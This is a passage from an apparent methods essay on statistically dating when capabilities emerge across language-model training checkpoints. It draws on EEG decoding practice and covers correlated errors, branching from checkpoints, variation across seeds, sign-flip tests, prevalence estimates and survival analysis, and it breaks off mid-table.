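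In the example of the steady rise, true accuracy passes 0.55 at step 5,000. With 2,000 items, the expected scores give an interval from step 3,000 to step 7,000. With 200 items, the backward tests reach step 11,000, but the forward tests will more often than not fail at step 0, because a score of 0.50 on 200 items doesn't rule out 0.55. The researcher could then say only that the model had passed 0.55 by step 11,000. One unlucky failure late in training ends the backward series far too soon, so the method suits capabilities whose final accuracy is well above the threshold.

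When a rule is too complicated for such tests, the researcher can use resampling instead, which means drawing items with replacement, repeating the entire dating procedure and recording how much the date varies. *Learning to Read Out* applies a similar check to its search for the period in which a model's output weights reorganize most. It describes the weights with thousands of features and repeats the search on 400 resampled sets of those features. In Pythia-160M, 370 of the 400 searches chose the window from step 512 to about step 1,600. In Pythia-6.9B, only 222 did, and 134 chose a window from step 9,000 to step 28,000. Reporting only the earlier window for Pythia-6.9B would leave out a plausible alternative.

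### Comparing two onsets

Researchers often care more about the order in which capabilities appear than about their dates, such as whether a model learns syntax before facts. Dating each capability separately is not enough to establish that order. Suppose accuracy on two tasks starts to rise at step 0, by 0.01 per 1,000 steps on the first and by 0.02 on the second. With 200 items and a Bonferroni correction, the estimated onset is near step 12,000 for the first task and near step 6,000 for the second, although both began to improve at the same time.

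In the EEG study, the onset for orientation was 92 milliseconds, compared with 72 for the other three features, but orientation was also harder to decode, and weaker decoding tends to produce a later onset. When the patterns appeared in faster succession, the onsets for colour and contrast moved from 72 to 80 milliseconds. Grootswagers and colleagues did not interpret this as a delay in the brain, because decoding was also weaker and the times of peak accuracy barely changed.

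If two onset estimates are late by the same amount, the difference between them is still correct. Rousselet simulated two groups of 20 people, dated each person's onset with change-point detection and compared the group means. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimated difference was unbiased, including when one group's true onsets were 10 milliseconds later. The two groups had equally strong signals, though. The estimated difference would be biased if one signal were weaker or rose more slowly, as in the example with two tasks.

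Comparing two onset dates directly estimates the difference between them and its uncertainty together. The researcher gives both tasks the same number of items, resamples the items of each, dates both capabilities with the same rule, and subtracts one date from the other. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences shows whether the data support the claim that one capability appeared before the other. If both tasks use the same items, each resample should include the same items for both.

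Sometimes a single checkpoint can show that information is decodable before the model uses it. *Learning to Read Out* compares a probe on Pythia-6.9B with the model's own preference for "are" or "is" after prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". At step 512, the probe scores 0.93 and the model's choices score 0.50 on the same 320 prompts, so the number of the subject was clearly decodable before the model used it to choose the verb. The model's accuracy had already risen by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in that analysis, so the checkpoints are too far apart to measure how much earlier the number became decodable.

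## How checkpoints depend on one another

Neighbouring checkpoints tend to have similar accuracies, as do neighbouring moments in a brain recording. The voltage at an electrode changes little in 5 milliseconds, so an unusually high reading at 80 milliseconds will probably still be high at 85.

A brain experiment repeats the whole time course with every picture. Noise in one trial may last for many samples, but most of it is gone by the next trial. The experiment with animate and inanimate objects had 1,536 trials from each of twenty people. A training run, by contrast, happens once, and the network at step 5,000 is the network at step 4,000 after 1,000 more updates.

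We can write the measured accuracy at step t as

A(t) = μ(t) + r(t) + e(t)

Here μ(t) is the average accuracy at step t over all runs the same training recipe could produce with different seeds, r(t) is this run's deviation from that average, and e(t) is the error from testing a limited number of items. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar values of μ(t) partly because they share training conditions such as the learning-rate schedule. They have similar values of r(t) because training continues from the earlier checkpoint's weights, and similar values of e(t) because they are tested on the same items.

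Testing more items reduces e(t) but leaves r(t) unchanged. Suppose the standard deviation across runs at a given step is 0.03. One run's accuracy on 200 items then estimates μ(t) with a standard error of 0.046. The standard error falls to 0.032 with 2,000 items, but is still 0.030 with 20,000. A brain experiment with twenty people has twenty separate values of r(t), so the researcher can see how much they vary, but with a single training run, no analysis can separate r(t) from μ(t).

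### Inherited weights

Each training step makes a small change to the existing weights, so most peculiarities of a network at step 4,000 are still there at step 5,000. Van der Wal and colleagues provide some evidence of how long such peculiarities last. They compared small Pythia models' answers to multiple-choice science questions, scoring agreement as 0 at chance level and 1 when all answers match. From about step 10,000 on, agreement between runs with different seeds stayed near 0.5, while agreement between a checkpoint and the final checkpoint of its own run rose from about 0.5 towards 1. Both comparisons used the same questions, so the extra agreement within a run must come from its shared history.

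Some of a run's peculiarities probably date from early in training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small perturbations during an initial phase make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly. In language models it may last longer. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a 77-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps. They copied a checkpoint, slightly perturbed the copy's weights, and trained both versions on identical batches. After a perturbation at step 2,000, the two versions answered 28 of 200 questions about everyday physics differently, yet both got 56% right. Each question has two possible answers, so the perturbed version must have gained 14 correct answers and lost 14. The same perturbation at step 4,000 changed no answers. In two repetitions with other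 seeds, the sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on these questions, so many of the answers were probably close to ties. The result still suggests that the date when average accuracy rises can be much more stable than the date when a model first gets a particular question right.

Because each checkpoint inherits weights from earlier ones, results from a single run support conclusions only about that run. If a probe succeeds at 100 late checkpoints of one run, we have good evidence that this run has the information, but not 100 independent pieces of evidence that the training recipe produces it. Inherited weights do not raise the false-positive rate of a test that compares items, because the networks are fixed in such a test.

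Inherited weights cause errors in analyses that treat checkpoints as independent data points, such as an ordinary regression of accuracy on training step. If deviations at neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, and this correlation decays geometrically with distance, the average of 100 checkpoints is only about as precise as the average of five independent ones.

### The same items at every checkpoint

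Checkpoint studies usually test every checkpoint on the same items. This makes comparisons between checkpoints more precise, just as pairing does in comparisons with untrained networks, but it also means that an unlucky choice of items affects the whole series. Suppose the plural subjects in a set of 200 prompts happen to be slightly rarer words than the singular ones. A probe can learn this difference from the training folds and use it on the test fold, because both come from the same set. Every checkpoint whose hidden states reflect word frequency may then score above 50%, and the advantage would disappear with other prompts.

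Shared errors of this kind weaken the rule that requires several significant checkpoints in a row. If there is nothing to decode and the errors are independent, three tests at the 5% level all give false positives with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125. If the errors are identical, the probability is 0.05, and the second and third tests add no protection. The table shows intermediate cases, assuming normally distributed errors and the same correlation between each pair of checkpoints.

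| Correlation between errors | Probability of three false positives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000125 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.05 |

These probabilities are for three particular checkpoints. Over a whole series of 154, the rule works worst when errors are partly dependent, because false positives have many separate chances to occur and each one tends to last. A run of three false positives appears in two-thirds of series when a false positive recurs at the next checkpoint with probability 0.7, as calculated earlier, but in only 5% of series when errors coincide completely.

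Neuroscientists have used a version of this rule since Guthrie and Buchwald proposed it in 1991. Their method sets the required number of successive significant results from the length of the recording and the correlation between neighbouring samples. For 154 checkpoints, the same reasoning requires three successive significant results if errors are independent, 12 if a false positive recurs with probability 0.7, and 26 if that probability is 0.9. *EEG to Primary Rewards*, which examined the effects of brain stimulation, had a correlation of 0.997 between neighbouring samples, so it required 129 successive results significant at the 10% level, about one second of recording, to count an effect as significant at the 5% level.

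Piai, Dahlslätt and Maris, in *Statistically comparing EEG/MEG waveforms through successive significant univariate tests*, surveyed 58 studies that used the method and found that only 10% reported calculating the correlation. The most common requirement was 11 significant tests in a row, whatever the data. They then took real EEG from 14 people, randomly split each person's trials into two sets, and tested for a difference between the sets 1,000 times. False positives became more common with shorter required runs, longer recordings and stronger smoothing of the signal. Smoothing an accuracy curve by averaging neighbouring checkpoints would also produce more false positives, because it spreads each lucky score across several checkpoints.

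To set the minimum run length for a series of checkpoints, a researcher can shuffle the item labels repeatedly, apply each shuffle to every checkpoint, and record the longest run of significant results each time. The 95th percentile of these lengths is the threshold. This gives only weak control, so the rule can still date a real effect too early. Piai and colleagues report that 32% of the studies they surveyed nevertheless used the rule to infer exactly when two signals began or stopped differing.

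With checkpoints, a better remedy is to test each one on different items. The errors from the choice of test items are then independent, and the figure of 0.000125 applies again. The probes can still share training items, because a coincidence in those items will not hold in new test items. Testing 154 checkpoints on 2,000 new items each requires 308,000 items. A program can easily generate that many for a task such as tracking objects in boxes, but a task about capital cities can use only about 200 countries.

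A less demanding plan is to draw the whole curve with one set of items and then retest a few checkpoints around the proposed onset on new ones. Five retests require a correction for only five tests, because the new items played no part in choosing the checkpoints. Researchers can retest a saved checkpoint because it doesn't change. Apart from small numerical differences between machines, it gives the same hidden states for the same item every time. Repeating an item therefore adds no information, unlike showing an object 32 times in a brain study, which helps to average out noise because the brain responds a little differently each time.

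### Training conditions that runs share

Different runs of the same recipe are also not fully independent. The original Pythia models of all sizes processed the same text in the same order. If the text around step 50,000 happened to contain a lot of computer code, accuracy on some task might rise at the same checkpoint in all eight sizes, but we would have seen the effect of only one data order.

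Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, allows for this kind of dependence by counting each pair of models as one unit in every statistical test. Each pair consists of two small transformers trained on modular addition with the same initial weights and the same sequence of batches but different weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training.

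Runs with different data orders can still share a learning-rate schedule. In Pythia, the learning rate rises until step 1,430 and then gradually falls. Van der Wal and colleagues used this schedule in all their runs. They found that performance begins to improve around step 1,000 in models of all sizes. They concluded that core semantic functions emerge at a consistent stage regardless of model size or seed. We can't tell from their runs whether the timing is consistent because of how these functions develop or because every run had the same schedule.

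Accuracy at many checkpoints can also shift because the learning rate changed, rather than because of new text. To measure how disagreement between runs depends on the amount of training, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) used their own models in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They judged the intermediate checkpoints of public models unreliable for this purpose because the learning rate was still changing.

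A rise in accuracy caused by shared training conditions is real and will recur in other runs of the same recipe. The mistake is to attribute its timing to the capability rather than the recipe, and more seeds with the same schedule will only make that mistake look better supported. Probing several unrelated capabilities is a useful check, because a common cause is likely if they all improve at the same checkpoint.

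A stronger check is to change the condition, as *Learning to Read Out* did with four models of 31 million parameters, trained on the same text from the same initial weights. It measured when recurring patterns in the output weights peaked in strength. Each fourfold increase in the learning rate of the output weights moved the median peak one checkpoint earlier, from step 128 to 64 and then to 32. The median stayed at step 64 when the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises, was halved from 1,430 steps to 715.

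The warm-up result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the learning rate rises linearly, halving the warm-up only doubles the learning rate at these early steps. If a fourfold increase moves the peak by one checkpoint, a doubling might move it by half a checkpoint, which would be too small to detect with the available checkpoints. Each condition also had only one run.

### What can be shuffled or resampled within one run

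The label shuffles that correct for testing many checkpoints keep each item's results at all checkpoints together. Similarly, Rousselet describes how brain researchers reassign whole trials, keeping each trial's time points together.

The same principle applies when resampling items to see how much an onset date varies, so each resampled item keeps its results from every checkpoint. If the middle 95% of the estimates lie between steps 8,000 and 12,000, another sample of similar items would probably have given a date in or near that range for this run. The interval doesn't show how much the date would vary between runs with different seeds. Rousselet calculates intervals for brain data by resampling both participants and the trials within each participant, so the intervals include both kinds of variation. A training run corresponds to a participant, so a study with one run has nothing to resample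 at that level. Resampling layers or checkpoints can't show how runs differ, because they all come from the same run.

Shuffling the order of the checkpoints is not a valid way to test for a sudden improvement, because it only tests whether the order matters at all, and in training it nearly always does. Suppose a researcher suspects a sudden improvement at step 20,000, compares the average accuracy before and after that step, and repeats the comparison with the checkpoints in random order. The real difference will almost certainly exceed the shuffled ones, but it would even if accuracy had risen steadily throughout training.

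The test fails even without systematic improvement. If accuracy drifts, moving up or down a little at random from each checkpoint to the next, a series of 154 checkpoints will usually show a marked trend in one direction. Shuffling the order destroys that trend, so most such series would appear to have a significant trend.

Circular shifts preserve more of the structure. A circular shift moves every value in a series by the same number of positions, and values pushed off the end return at the start, so the series keeps its shape except at the join. *Learning to Read Out* uses this method to test whether a model's output weights reorganize in one particular period. It measures six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far the patterns in the output weights rotate and how much their strength changes. For each period, it combines the six measures into a geometric mean,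 which is high only if all six are fairly high. It then shifts each measure by a different random amount, recalculates the scores, and repeats this 200 times.

The period from step 512 to about step 1,600 had p = 0.005 in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, the lowest value possible with 200 repetitions, and p = 0.04 in Pythia-6.9B. The highest-scoring period in OLMo-2-7B had p = 0.12, so it did not stand out. The p-values seem to apply to each period separately, although the researchers selected the period that stood out most. If so, the result for Pythia-6.9B might not remain significant after correction for the number of periods.

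The shifts test only whether the six changes coincide more closely than they would if their timings were unrelated. A low p-value is not evidence that a capability appeared in that period, and it does not explain why the changes coincide. All six might be large early in training because everything in the network changes quickly then.

A circular shift makes little sense for a single accuracy curve. If the model has acquired a capability, the shift places its high final accuracy just before its low initial accuracy, creating a sudden drop that no training run would be expected to produce. When checkpoints are unevenly spaced, shifting by position can also make a change that took one step appear to take several thousand.

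### Slow drift and the block-design error

Dependence over time can also make a classifier seem to decode something it doesn't. Spampinato and colleagues recorded EEG from six people who looked at 2,000 pictures, 50 from each of 40 categories. They reported that a classifier identified the category with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. But they used a block design, showing all 50 pictures of a category one after another. EEG signals drift slowly, so readings taken within the same half-minute resemble one another whatever the person is looking at. Because the training and test trials for a category came from the same block, a classifier could succeed by recognising the block instead of the category.

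Li, Johansen and colleagues argue in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* that this is what happened. When they repeated the experiment with new volunteers, using the block design and no filtering of slow changes, accuracy was similarly high, but with the pictures in random order, every classifier performed at chance. They then gave each block of randomly mixed pictures an arbitrary label, and without filtering, classifiers predicted these labels almost perfectly. In the original data, removing slow changes from the signal reduced accuracy from about 93% to about 32%.

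A reply, *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), disputes this explanation. It reports about 50% accuracy on the original data with other classifiers, but accuracy at or near chance on recordings made between blocks, when the screen was blank. It argues that if drift were enough to identify a block, the blank periods should have been decodable too. It attributes the strong drift in the data of Li and colleagues to overly long recording sessions.

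The blank-screen result is evidence against drift as the whole explanation, but the original recordings can't settle the question. Each person saw each category in only one block, so the effects of category and block can't be separated within a person's data. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on five people and tested them on the sixth, and accuracy fell to chance. That test removes the shared blocks, but classifying recordings from an unfamiliar brain is harder anyway. Showing the categories in random order avoids confounding category with block.

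The same error can occur with checkpoints if a researcher pools hidden states from different stages of training and fits a single probe. The weights change during training, so hidden states reveal roughly which checkpoint they came from. Suppose the probe has to predict whether the model will answer an item correctly, and the model gets 20% right at the early checkpoints and 80% at the late ones. A probe that detects only the stage of training can be correct 80% of the time, without distinguishing one item from another, by outputting "wrong" for every early example and "right" for every late one.

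Fitting a separate probe at each checkpoint, as time-resolved decoding does, prevents this. A researcher who needs a pooled probe should calculate its accuracy within each checkpoint, giving equal weight to right and wrong answers, which would reduce the score in this example to 50%. All copies of an item also have to be in the same fold, because otherwise the probe may train on the item's hidden state at step 10,000 and be tested on a nearly identical one at step 11,000. The arbitrary labels used by Li and colleagues are also a useful control. If a pooled probe can learn random labels assigned to whole checkpoints, it can detect the stage of training.

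### Branching from a checkpoint

A researcher can continue training from a saved checkpoint as many times as the budget allows. Each continuation, called a branch, can change the order of the text, its content or the learning rate. No experiment can similarly return a person's brain to an earlier state and let it develop again.

A branch that starts from a checkpoint's published weights doesn't truly continue the original run unless the researcher also restores the optimizer's state. AdamW, the optimizer used to train many language models, keeps running averages of past gradients (the directions in which each weight should change) and of their squares, and uses both to calculate the next update. When Liu, Xie and colleagues perturbed these averages instead of the weights, the subsequent updates diverged about as much as when they perturbed the weights.

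Truong ran three pairs of continuations from each checkpoint, with a temporary increase in weight decay in one branch of each pair. Both branches used the same batches and random numbers, so only the weight decay differed. Every pair had its own sequence of batches, because using one sequence for all checkpoints would have made their results dependent. Truong also reran some branches unchanged and checked that the two runs matched to the last bit. After 500 steps, the response to the extra weight decay had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 would mean that repeated pairs from a checkpoint agreed perfectly. Reliability fell over longer continuations as chance differences accumulated.

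Researchers can use paired branches to test what caused an onset. Suppose a capability appears between steps 7,000 and 8,000, and a researcher suspects that a particular set of documents in that interval caused it. The researcher trains five pairs of branches from the checkpoint at step 6,000 to step 10,000. The two branches in a pair train on the same text in the same order, except that one has neutral text in place of the suspect documents. The order of the remaining text differs from pair to pair.

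If the documents make no difference, the two branches in a pair are equally likely to have the higher accuracy at step 8,000. The branch with the original documents would then be ahead in all five pairs with probability 1/32 (about 0.03). Three pairs would not be enough, since the lowest possible p-value would be 1/8. The ten branches require 40,000 training steps in total, a little over a quarter of a full Pythia run.

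The conclusion applies to networks that start from this checkpoint. Branches share everything that happened before they separated, so they can't show whether an earlier onset would recur, and they also differ less than full runs do. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this in small models that predict text character by character. They branched runs at several points, gave each branch the remaining text in a different order, and compared the disagreement between the finished branches with the disagreement between fully separate runs. The share of disagreement lost was approximately

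0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b is the amount of training before the branch and T is the total. Branching after an eighth of training loses about 34% of the disagreement, and branching halfway loses about 63%. Even branching after only 0.5% of training loses about 8%. The formula describes disagreement in predictions at the end of training, and variation in onset dates may follow a different pattern. But a researcher who used late branches in place of separate runs would probably underestimate how much the date of an onset varies.

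## Variation between training runs

A claim that a training recipe produces a capability at around step 5,000 also applies to runs that nobody has trained, so it needs evidence from more than one run. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times, with different initial weights and data orders, so that researchers could study the procedure. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips.

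*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) shows how single runs can mislead. Grokking occurs when a network fits its training examples perfectly but only much later starts to get new examples right. Single runs of a 12,000-parameter network suggested three findings, including that training on a graphics processor suppresses grokking. Comparing many runs with different random seeds showed that all three were effects of the seed.

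Suppose a researcher could repeat a training recipe thousands of times, and let F(t) be the share of runs that have acquired the capability by step t. F starts at or near zero, then rises and levels off at the share that acquire the capability before training ends. The curve therefore shows both the distribution of onset dates and the share of runs with no onset. A single date, such as the median, is a good summary only if nearly every run acquires the capability at about the same time.

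### Onset dates in ten runs of Pythia

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, dated capabilities in ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In their main task, the prompt contains a string and then the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. They count the capability as emerged in a run if the model ranks the correct token as most likely at the final checkpoint.

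For each run that passes, Baherwani and colleagues search for the first checkpoint with the correct answer. They use a binary search, which tests a checkpoint in the middle of the series, keeps the half that must contain the change, and repeats. This takes about eight evaluations instead of 154. The date is the midpoint between the first correct checkpoint and the one before it, so a change between steps 512 and 1,000 is dated to step 756. The search works only if the model keeps answering correctly after the first correct checkpoint, which they report having checked.

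Runs with the same model size acquired the capability at very different points in training, and some of the smaller models never did. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models tended to succeed earlier. Most runs often failed at a harder task, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, even at about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters).

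The probability of the correct token usually jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues looked at attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns. If the formation of these patterns depends partly on chance, the date when the capability appears should vary between runs.

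However, each date is based on a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that onsets differ between prompts for the same task, even within a run. When they tested several copying prompts on the 410-million-parameter models, only seven of the ten runs solved all of them. Some of the variation in the dates may therefore be specific to the chosen prompt rather than true of copying in general.

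### Why other studies find consistent timing

Van der Wal and colleagues found that performance changed at consistent times across the same Pythia runs. They also trained probes for seven linguistic properties, including part of speech, sentiment and topic. At every model size, probe scores began to improve around step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000, with little difference between seeds.

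The two studies are compatible because a probe score averages over many examples, and the date when an average rises can vary less between runs than the date when the model gets a single example right. Information can also become decodable at a similar point in each run while the model's use of it varies.

In two of the ten Pythia runs with 410 million parameters, the loss spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly, so a researcher who trained only one run would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an unstable one. Van der Wal and colleagues also sorted checkpoints into five states based on statistics of their weights. At 160 million parameters, the second change of state came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of only 800 steps across seeds. At 410 million, it came at step 35,000 with a spread of 24,100 steps, even after excluding the two unstable runs.

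A capability can appear at a similar point in different training runs but be implemented in different parts of the network. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) examined how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Across nine training runs of the 14-million-parameter model, performance changed sharply at similar checkpoints. The attention head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

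Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Subspace Chronicles*, where they probed 58 checkpoints from each of five BERT seeds. The probes scored about the same across seeds, but the directions they used in the hidden states differed by more than 80 degrees, where 90 would mean no overlap. A probe trained on one run is unlikely to work on another, so researchers need to fit new probes for every run, just as neuroscientists fit a new classifier for every person. A rule for choosing the layer will also transfer better than a fixed layer number.

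*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports tightly grouped dates for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The evidence comes from three seeds in each of six training configurations. Three runs are enough to estimate a typical date, but they can easily miss a minority of late runs. If one run in five is late, a set of three will contain no late runs about half the time.

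Even five runs can be misleading. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing in 190 runs, ten at each of 19 network widths. At one width, each of the first five runs had a delay of at least one epoch (one pass through the training data), which suggested that networks of this width always generalize late. But three of the next five runs had no delay.

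Variation probably also depends on the capability. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds. After a brief initial phase, the predictions rapidly became more alike, then rapidly diverged, and then slowly converged again, except in the smaller models, which never reconverged. Predictions of frequent tokens and function words converged faster than those of rare tokens and content words. Onsets may therefore vary more for capabilities that depend on rare words.

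### When runs split into two groups

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers and tested them on longer problems than those in training. At many model sizes, the distribution of accuracy across runs had two peaks, because some runs solved the longer problems and others failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while average accuracy rose more smoothly. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both mostly changed gradually.

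The same average can therefore describe very different sets of runs. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from training examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Nearly all the three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the two rules. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%, so the six-layer average may not be close to any single run's score.

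Zhao and colleagues still found two peaks when they measured loss, which varies continuously, instead of accuracy, so the peaks are not just a result of accuracy counting nearly correct answers as wrong. They also gave the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, trained it further with 80 seeds, and tested it on multiple-choice questions. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the results are from the closest single-peaked distribution, rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The loss on the training text had only one peak, so runs can look alike in overall loss while differing in a particular capability.

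These experiments compare finished models of different sizes or with different training data, but averaging causes the same problem across checkpoints. Suppose accuracy in every run jumps from c to a at that run's onset. The average over runs is then

average accuracy at step t = c + (a − c) × F(t)

If ten runs each jump from a score of 0.50 to 0.90, the first at step 10,000, the second at step 20,000, and so on up to step 100,000, their average score rises by 0.04 every 10,000 steps. This looks like steady learning, although each run improved in a single jump. If three of the runs never acquire the capability, the average levels off at 0.78, while the individual runs end at either 0.50 or 0.90.

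Plotting the runs separately avoids this mistake. A researcher can also align the runs at their estimated onsets before averaging, but this can make noise look like a jump, because each onset is by definition a point where the measured score was high. Estimating the onsets from half of the items and averaging the scores on the other half reduces this risk.

### Forty-eight runs of GPT-2

In an earlier study, *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) asked whether language models learn skills in a consistent order, as children do. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model 48 times with different seeds and ran 96 linguistic tests every 100 steps. Most of the tests compared grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, like those in BLiMP. By the end of training, all 48 models scored above chance on 64 of the tests.

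They dated each of these 64 skills to the step at which a model reached 90% of its final accuracy, after smoothing the accuracy curve over six checkpoints. They then ranked the skills by date within each run. The average correlation between two runs' rankings was 0.743, higher than in any of 1,000 repetitions with shuffled ranks.

The order was therefore quite consistent, but two features of the design probably make it look more consistent than it is. All the runs used the same test items, so a test with unusually easy items would have an early date in every run. The analysis also left out the 32 tests that at least one model failed, and these may cover the skills that vary most between runs.

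Evanson and colleagues divided the tests into early, middle and late groups, and in all three groups 95% of the tests were already improving within the first 300 steps. The groups differed mainly in how fast they improved. No single date marks the onset of skills like these, because the first improvement comes almost immediately and the 90% date mostly reflects the speed of learning. Reporting both dates would distinguish a skill that starts late from one that develops slowly.

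The first improvement in accuracy may also come from something other than the skill. Early in training, these models favoured plural verbs, so accuracy rose on sentences that needed a plural and fell on those that needed a singular. In the most complex sentences, the models did no better than chance when the noun nearest the verb differed in number from the subject. They passed the test overall because agreeing with the nearest noun often gives the right answer.

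### Testing for an effect across runs

To test whether a recipe improves accuracy, a researcher can use the sign-reversal test from the grammar task with runs in place of nouns. For each run, the researcher subtracts the accuracy at step 0 from the accuracy at each checkpoint. If training has no effect on the capability, each run's series of differences is as likely as the same series with all its signs reversed. The researcher therefore goes through every combination of reversed and unreversed runs, including the real data, in which no run is reversed. For each combination, the researcher divides the average difference across runs by its standard error at each checkpoint and stores the highest result. The corrected p-value at a checkpoint is the share of stored values that are at least as high as the value at that checkpoint in the real data.

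With R runs there are 2ᴿ combinations, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32 (0.031) with five runs and 1/1,024 (0.00098) with ten. Four runs can't give a significant result at the 5% level because their smallest possible p-value is 1/16 (0.063).

A Bonferroni correction over 154 checkpoints requires a p-value below 0.000325, which no checkpoint can reach with ten runs, however much they all improve. The correction needs at least twelve runs, which allow a p-value as low as 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. The maximum statistic already corrects for the number of checkpoints, so the researcher can compare its p-values with 0.05. With ten runs, a checkpoint passes if no more than 51 of the 1,024 stored values are at least as high as its own. With five runs, its value has to exceed the stored values from all 31 other combinations.

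Dividing by the standard error helps the test detect small early gains when later gains are large. Suppose all ten runs eventually gain 0.40. Reversing two runs still leaves a late average of 0.24, and 56 of the 1,024 combinations (5.5%) reverse two runs or fewer. With plain averages, no checkpoint with an average gain of 0.24 or less could then be significant, so the date would be far too late. But reversing two runs also makes the runs disagree, which increases the standard error, so the late average is only about 2.25 standard errors. A small early gain can exceed that if it is consistent across runs.

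The test assumes that the runs are independent, so each run should have its own items. If the runs share items, the test will count a coincidence in those items as ten separate pieces of evidence.

### How many runs have the capability

Decoding accuracy that is significantly above chance when averaged over training runs doesn't show that a capability is typical of the recipe. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015) explain why for brain decoding in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*. True decoding accuracy can't be below chance, because information can't be negative, so the average equals chance only if everyone is at chance. A significant average therefore shows only that the information is present in some people. A difference in brain activity, by contrast, can be positive in some people and negative in others, so its average can be zero even if many people show a difference.

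In their simulations, the usual test of average accuracy often detected an effect that only a small minority had. Sign-flipping can mislead in a similar way. If five of ten runs improve strongly and the other five stay near zero, the p-value at a single checkpoint is at most about 1/32, which is significant at the 0.05 level.

The argument applies less strictly to gains over an untrained network, because training can make information harder to decode. It doesn't apply to a model's own answers, which can be systematically wrong. But in both cases a minority of runs can still raise the average.

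Allefeld and colleagues propose estimating prevalence, the proportion of the population with the effect. Their method uses the lowest accuracy in the sample. Let p be the probability that a run with no information would score at least that high, and let γ be the share of runs that have the information. A run without the information reaches the lowest score with probability p, and a run with it does so with probability at most 1. The probability that all N runs reach it is therefore at most

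[(1 − γ) × p + γ]ᴺ

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for γ gives a lower limit with 95% confidence:

γ₀ = (0.05^(1/N) − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose the weakest of ten runs gets 113 of 200 items right, so p is about 0.04. The limit is then 0.73, and we can conclude that more than 73% of runs have the information. Even perfect scores could not raise the limit above 0.74 with ten runs or 0.55 with five. Allefeld and colleagues suggest calling an effect typical if more than half the population has it. Five runs can establish this if they all score clearly above chance.

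Because the method depends on the weakest run, one failure can make it useless. If nine runs score perfectly and the tenth gets 96 of 200 right, the limit falls to about 1%. When successes and failures are easy to tell apart, counting them and calculating a binomial confidence interval is better. Nine successes in ten give a 95% interval from about 55% to nearly 100%. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports such intervals, with 69.2% to 100% for ten successes in ten and 78.1% to 99.2% for 28 in 30. By the same calculation, the ten successes at 160 million parameters in the copying experiment are compatible with a recipe that fails in up to 31% of runs.

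Allefeld and colleagues also correct their limit for testing many places in the brain, but the correction assumes the effect is confined to a small area. A lasting capability is present at most checkpoints after its onset, so it is safer to estimate prevalence at one checkpoint chosen in advance, such as the last.

### Runs without an onset

If a run ends at step 143,000 without the capability, we know that its onset, if it would ever have one, lies after that step. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, handles it without inventing a date or discarding the run. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of runs still without the capability at step t is

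S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each onset date up to t. Here dᵢ is the number of runs with that onset date, and nᵢ is the number still in training and without the capability just before it. The estimate of F(t) is 1 − S(t). If every run continues to the end, this is simply the share of runs that have succeeded so far. The formula becomes useful when some runs stop early. A run that crashes at step 50,000 without an onset counts in every nᵢ up to then and in none afterwards. This is valid only if the reason for stopping has nothing to do with the capability, so it fails if a developer ends runs because they are learning badly.

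Leaving out unsuccessful runs can make a better recipe look worse. Suppose seven of ten runs of recipe A acquire a capability, at steps 20,000, 30,000, 30,000, 45,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 110,000. Recipe B has the same seven dates, but its other three runs also succeed, at steps 120,000, 130,000 and 140,000.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an onset by step 143,000 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
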